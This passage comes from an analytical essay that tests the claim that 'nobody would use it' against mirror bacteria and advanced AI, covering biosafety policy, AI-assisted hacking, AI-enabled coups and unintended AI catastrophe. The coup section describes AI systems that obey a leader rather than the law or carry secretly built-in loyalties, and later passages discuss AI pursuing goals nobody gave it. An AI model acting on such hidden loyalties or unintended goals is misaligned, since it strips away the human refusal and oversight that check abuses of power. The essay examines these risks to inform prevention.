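The argument about motive treats it as settled that anyone who released a mirror bacterium would die of it, but the forecast is uncertain and says only that a catastrophe can't be ruled out. An official German committee on biological safety reviewed the warning in 2025 and supported its main findings. But *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the evidence that mirror bacteria would evade immune systems is weaker than the evidence that most antibiotics would fail against them. Paul-Enguerrand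 Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants laboratories to test for immune evasion, which they could do without bringing mirror life any closer. A reassuring result would be very welcome, but it would also give a would-be user less reason to fear for their own life.

Premise 2, that everyone able to use the capability would know the danger, has become more plausible since the warning. Scientists had written in *Science* as early as 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. Yet Tom Ireland reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells and "safely deploy" them. Anyone with the skills to make a mirror bacterium today would very likely have heard that it might be disastrous. Knowing this will deter nearly all of them, but it would make the bacterium more attractive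 to someone who wants a disaster.

### How writers on mirror life treat motive

The two scientists writing in Think Global Health found it hard to imagine anyone wanting mirror bacteria as a weapon, but they called the creation of these bacteria by "extreme malicious actors" a "real concern". They also found it hard to imagine how anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated person once the technology was feasible. So they want to keep it from becoming feasible for most people, so that the world never has to rely on everyone's good intentions.

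Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, put more weight on how little there is to gain from mirror bacteria. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* compares them with nuclear weapons. In January 1946, when governments agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy, the United States had already used two atomic bombs and other countries wanted their own. By most accounts, a mirror bacterium would give its owner very little benefit, whereas a nuclear weapon gives its owner a strategic advantage.

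That comparison is a good guide to what most governments would want, but some policy researchers have tried to imagine the exceptions. In one scenario that RAND has worked through, international tensions lead to the development of a new biological weapon. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many scientists and officials initially think self-regulation may be enough, but react very differently once they have heard RAND's scenarios. Their reaction shows that the scenarios are persuasive, but it doesn't show how likely they are.

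The British government's science office held an expert meeting on mirror life in January 2025. Its notes, reproduced in part in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026), recommend an international agreement but acknowledge that it "could, of course, be ignored by bad actors". *Mirror Life*, a March 2026 briefing by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, says that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, which would widen the range of actors who might try.

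None of these writers estimates how many people would want to use a mirror bacterium. The field is still very small. James Smith, another of the scientists behind the warning, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that probably ten people were working on it full time, and that mirror bacteria were the worst biological threat he had seen described.

### Why small benefits make a ban easier

A ban on mirror bacteria would require scientists to give up very little. Mirror-image molecules may be useful as medicines, because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already make them without a living mirror cell. No company sells a product that depends on mirror bacteria, and no army has them. The scientists writing in Think Global Health knew of nobody who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life.

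Even so, governments and funders have moved slowly. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. In October 2025 Britain's main public research funder added mirror biology to a list of subjects with potential for misuse. Renaissance Philanthropy, an American funder, went further the next month and publicly explained why it would not fund work toward mirror organisms. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In February 2026 Fady was disappointed that no major scientific body had adopted one. He called not doing research that specifically aims to create mirror life "a simple ask". WHO published its questions and answers that month without calling for a ban.

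The biggest step so far came on 20 July 2026, when the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means work that makes biological agents more harmful. According to the policy's footnotes, this includes creating mirror organisms, and stopping all such research by American organizations would take a further law. Privately funded laboratories that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, though a laboratory that ignores them could be denied federal grants later.

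The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would stop research the country needs to deal with infectious diseases, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. This is a serious objection to restricting work on ordinary pathogens, because scientists may have to study a dangerous pathogen to treat the disease it causes. It is a much weaker objection to a ban on mirror organisms, which cause no disease now because none exist.

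Many of the people who would write laws on mirror life are still unfamiliar with it. On 17 November 2026 RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), an introduction for policymakers who might come across the idea in a briefing. The guide estimates that mirror life could be created in ten to thirty years. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has convened an international working group to recommend where to set limits.

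*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported in July that preventing mirror life was proving harder than people might think. Almost everyone agrees that nobody should build the whole organism, but they disagree about components that could help manufacturers make drugs and would also bring a mirror cell closer. The finished organism has few benefits, but some of the steps toward it are worth money, and the scientists who work on those steps have careers to protect.

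### What a ban can and can't do about misuse

Someone who wants to end all life would count the deaths as the benefit, and a ban doesn't change what that person wants.

A wish to use mirror bacteria as a weapon is much harder to act on if no laboratory ever makes one, because an attacker then has nothing to steal and nobody's work to copy. Cuéllar and colleagues suggest that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might produce one in less than ten years. A despairing loner doesn't have that much money, and a government that does would have to spend it on a weapon that might destroy its own harvests. Researchers who built a supposedly safe version that could live only in a laboratory would still be doing most of an attacker's work. Adamala and colleagues warn against building one because its safeguards might fail and others could use the same methods to make a version without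 them.

The ban matters even more for accidents. As an invented example, if ten laboratories kept mirror bacteria and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of an escape in any year, the chance of at least one escape over twenty years would be about 18 per cent. Not every escape would start an outbreak. *Microbial Primer*, a 2026 introduction to mirror bacteria, accepts that high-security laboratories greatly reduce the risk of dangerous microbes escaping, but adds that "no containment is perfect".

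Such an accident would most likely have happened to curious, well-funded scientists building mirror bacteria for good reasons, and they are also the people most likely to obey a ban. The LessWrong commenter's remark about small benefits is therefore a better argument than the one about "indiscriminate" harm.

Governments would still need a way to check compliance. Current health surveillance would miss mirror bacteria because its tests detect only molecules of the normal handedness. MacKenzie and colleagues have proposed an optical test that would distinguish mirror molecules from normal ones, and suggest that inspectors could use it if countries ever agree on a ban. They have not yet tried it, but they could do so safely on ordinary DNA, some of which naturally twists in the opposite direction from the rest.

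### People already use AI to attack others

People already use AI to do harm. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models.

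The attackers used familiar methods. The agency said that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen, so these attacks were nowhere near a catastrophe. But people wanted to break into computers long before they had AI agents, and it is unlikely that many more began wanting to in September. A more plausible explanation is that attacks became easier for people who already had a motive.

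In the payoff example, *s* is the share of the harm that the user suffers or cares about. For someone who breaks into a company's network from another country, *s* is close to zero. NotPetya damaged Russian companies because it spread by itself, but an attacker who directs an AI agent at one company has much less reason to worry about blowback. The main danger to the attacker is arrest, which depends on the police.

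These attacks show that "nobody would use it" is a weak argument once a capability is cheap, profitable and safe for its user. They are also weak evidence about who would kill millions of people, since most thieves wouldn't.

### Using AI to seize power

Amodei's essay on the dangers of AI carefully considers why a loner might not release a plague. It also discusses people who might use AI to take or keep control of a country or the world. He worries about swarms of autonomous weapons, surveillance of everything a population says, propaganda fitted to each listener, and strategic advice better than any human adviser could give. Autocrats now need many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse to do the worst things, but machines might not refuse.

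Amodei ranks the possible users by their access to AI, the power they already hold, and any history of repression. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second, because he thinks they need the technology to defend themselves but might use it against their own citizens. Non-democratic countries with large data centres are third and AI companies fourth, though he admits that it is awkward to say this as the head of an AI company. His company competes with Chinese developers, so he also has an interest in who is ranked first.

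The loners and terrorists who worry him most in biology don't appear in this ranking. He fears that a plague might appeal to people with little to lose, while AI-assisted tyranny would appeal to people who already have a great deal and want more. Their motive is fairly ordinary. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempted coups, about half of which succeeded. Plotters who failed often went to prison or died, and many must have known the risk.

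A would-be dictator has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, leak the plan or change sides. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a plotter could do without them if AI systems did their jobs. The paper identifies three things that would make a coup easier. A leader might openly deploy AI systems that obey the leader and not the law. Someone might secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that other people trust. Or a small group might have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. The head of an AI company, who commands no soldiers today, might be able to do some of this.

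A plotter's decision depends heavily on the chance of winning. Suppose a plotter thinks losing would be four times as bad as winning would be good. The attempt is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 80 per cent, the point at which winning is four times as likely as losing. This plotter won't try if disobedient soldiers keep the chance at 50 per cent, but will if obedient machines raise it to 90 per cent, even without becoming more ambitious or cruel.

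### Whether institutions and rivals would stop them

Sceptics reply that a powerful tool doesn't make its owner all-powerful, because courts, armies, voters and competitors resist. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that a system's capability is different from the power people give it, and that organizations adopt new technology slowly and keep control over much of what it does. They would rather strengthen defences throughout society than restrict AI to a few trusted developers, since that concentration could itself be dangerous. Defenders can also use AI, for example to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

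There is good evidence that such restraint can work. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers got in anyway and voted within hours to end it. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, partly credited citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Yoon had the motive, but the army's reluctance helped to defeat him, and autonomous weapons would replace the soldiers who can show such reluctance.

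Rivals abroad are another restraint, but Amodei isn't fully reassured that having nuclear weapons would protect them from domination. AI might help an attacker find submarines or interfere with the satellites that detect a launch. A takeover through surveillance and propaganda might never reach a clear point where a nuclear response made sense.

Fear of retaliation helped keep armies from using gas in the Second World War, and it may well keep governments from misusing AI against rivals who can hit back. The sceptics are probably right that would-be dictators face formidable obstacles today. Those obstacles are reasons to expect an attempt to fail, but the sceptics generally accept that someone might try.

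### When nobody intends the outcome

An AI disaster could also kill everyone, including whoever used the AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. It presents these as possibilities that people can work to avoid, and distinguishes outcomes that someone intends from outcomes that no one intends.

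"Nobody would use it" is a reply only to scenarios in which a person, group or state wants everyone dead. Very few do, for the same reasons that very few would release a mirror bacterium. Someone who uses AI to seize power wants to survive, and so does a general who hands decisions to AI because an enemy's machines are faster than any human officer. Either might lose control of the system or set off a war that neither side wanted. In those cases premise 1 is true, but the users weren't deterred because they didn't believe it when they made the decision.

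Researchers also worry about AI systems that pursue goals nobody meant to give them. Torres counted superintelligent AI among the agents who might destroy the world, but the argument's premises are about the people who might use a capability. If a system could kill everyone without any person wanting it to, even knowing every person's motives would not reveal the danger. How likely this is remains one of the most disputed questions about AI.

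| Premise | Mirror bacteria | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The harm would reach the user | Probably true if the worst forecast is right, since protection would be partial at best | False for most theft and for a successful seizure of power; true if a user loses control of a system that kills everyone |
| 2. Everyone able to use it would know this | More plausible since the 2024 warning, though a group might wrongly think itself protected | Doubtful, because experts disagree about how easily a user could lose control |
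| 3. Everyone able to use it would care enough to refrain | True of almost everyone, but not of an omnicidal actor | Little help where users expect to gain; true of almost everyone where they expect to die |
| 4. A threat would bring no gain | Uncertain: the threat would be hard to believe but very frightening | False: criminals already extort money by threatening to leak data or keep it locked |
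| 5. Release could only be deliberate | False, because laboratories have accidents | False, because a system can do harm that nobody intended |

The two cases may come to overlap. Cuéllar and colleagues mention that AI could help scientists create mirror bacteria sooner than expected. The United States Government does not generally prohibit purely computational research on new biological agents, but its July policy applies once someone proposes to create a computer-designed agent. The government has asked the White House science office to convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI.
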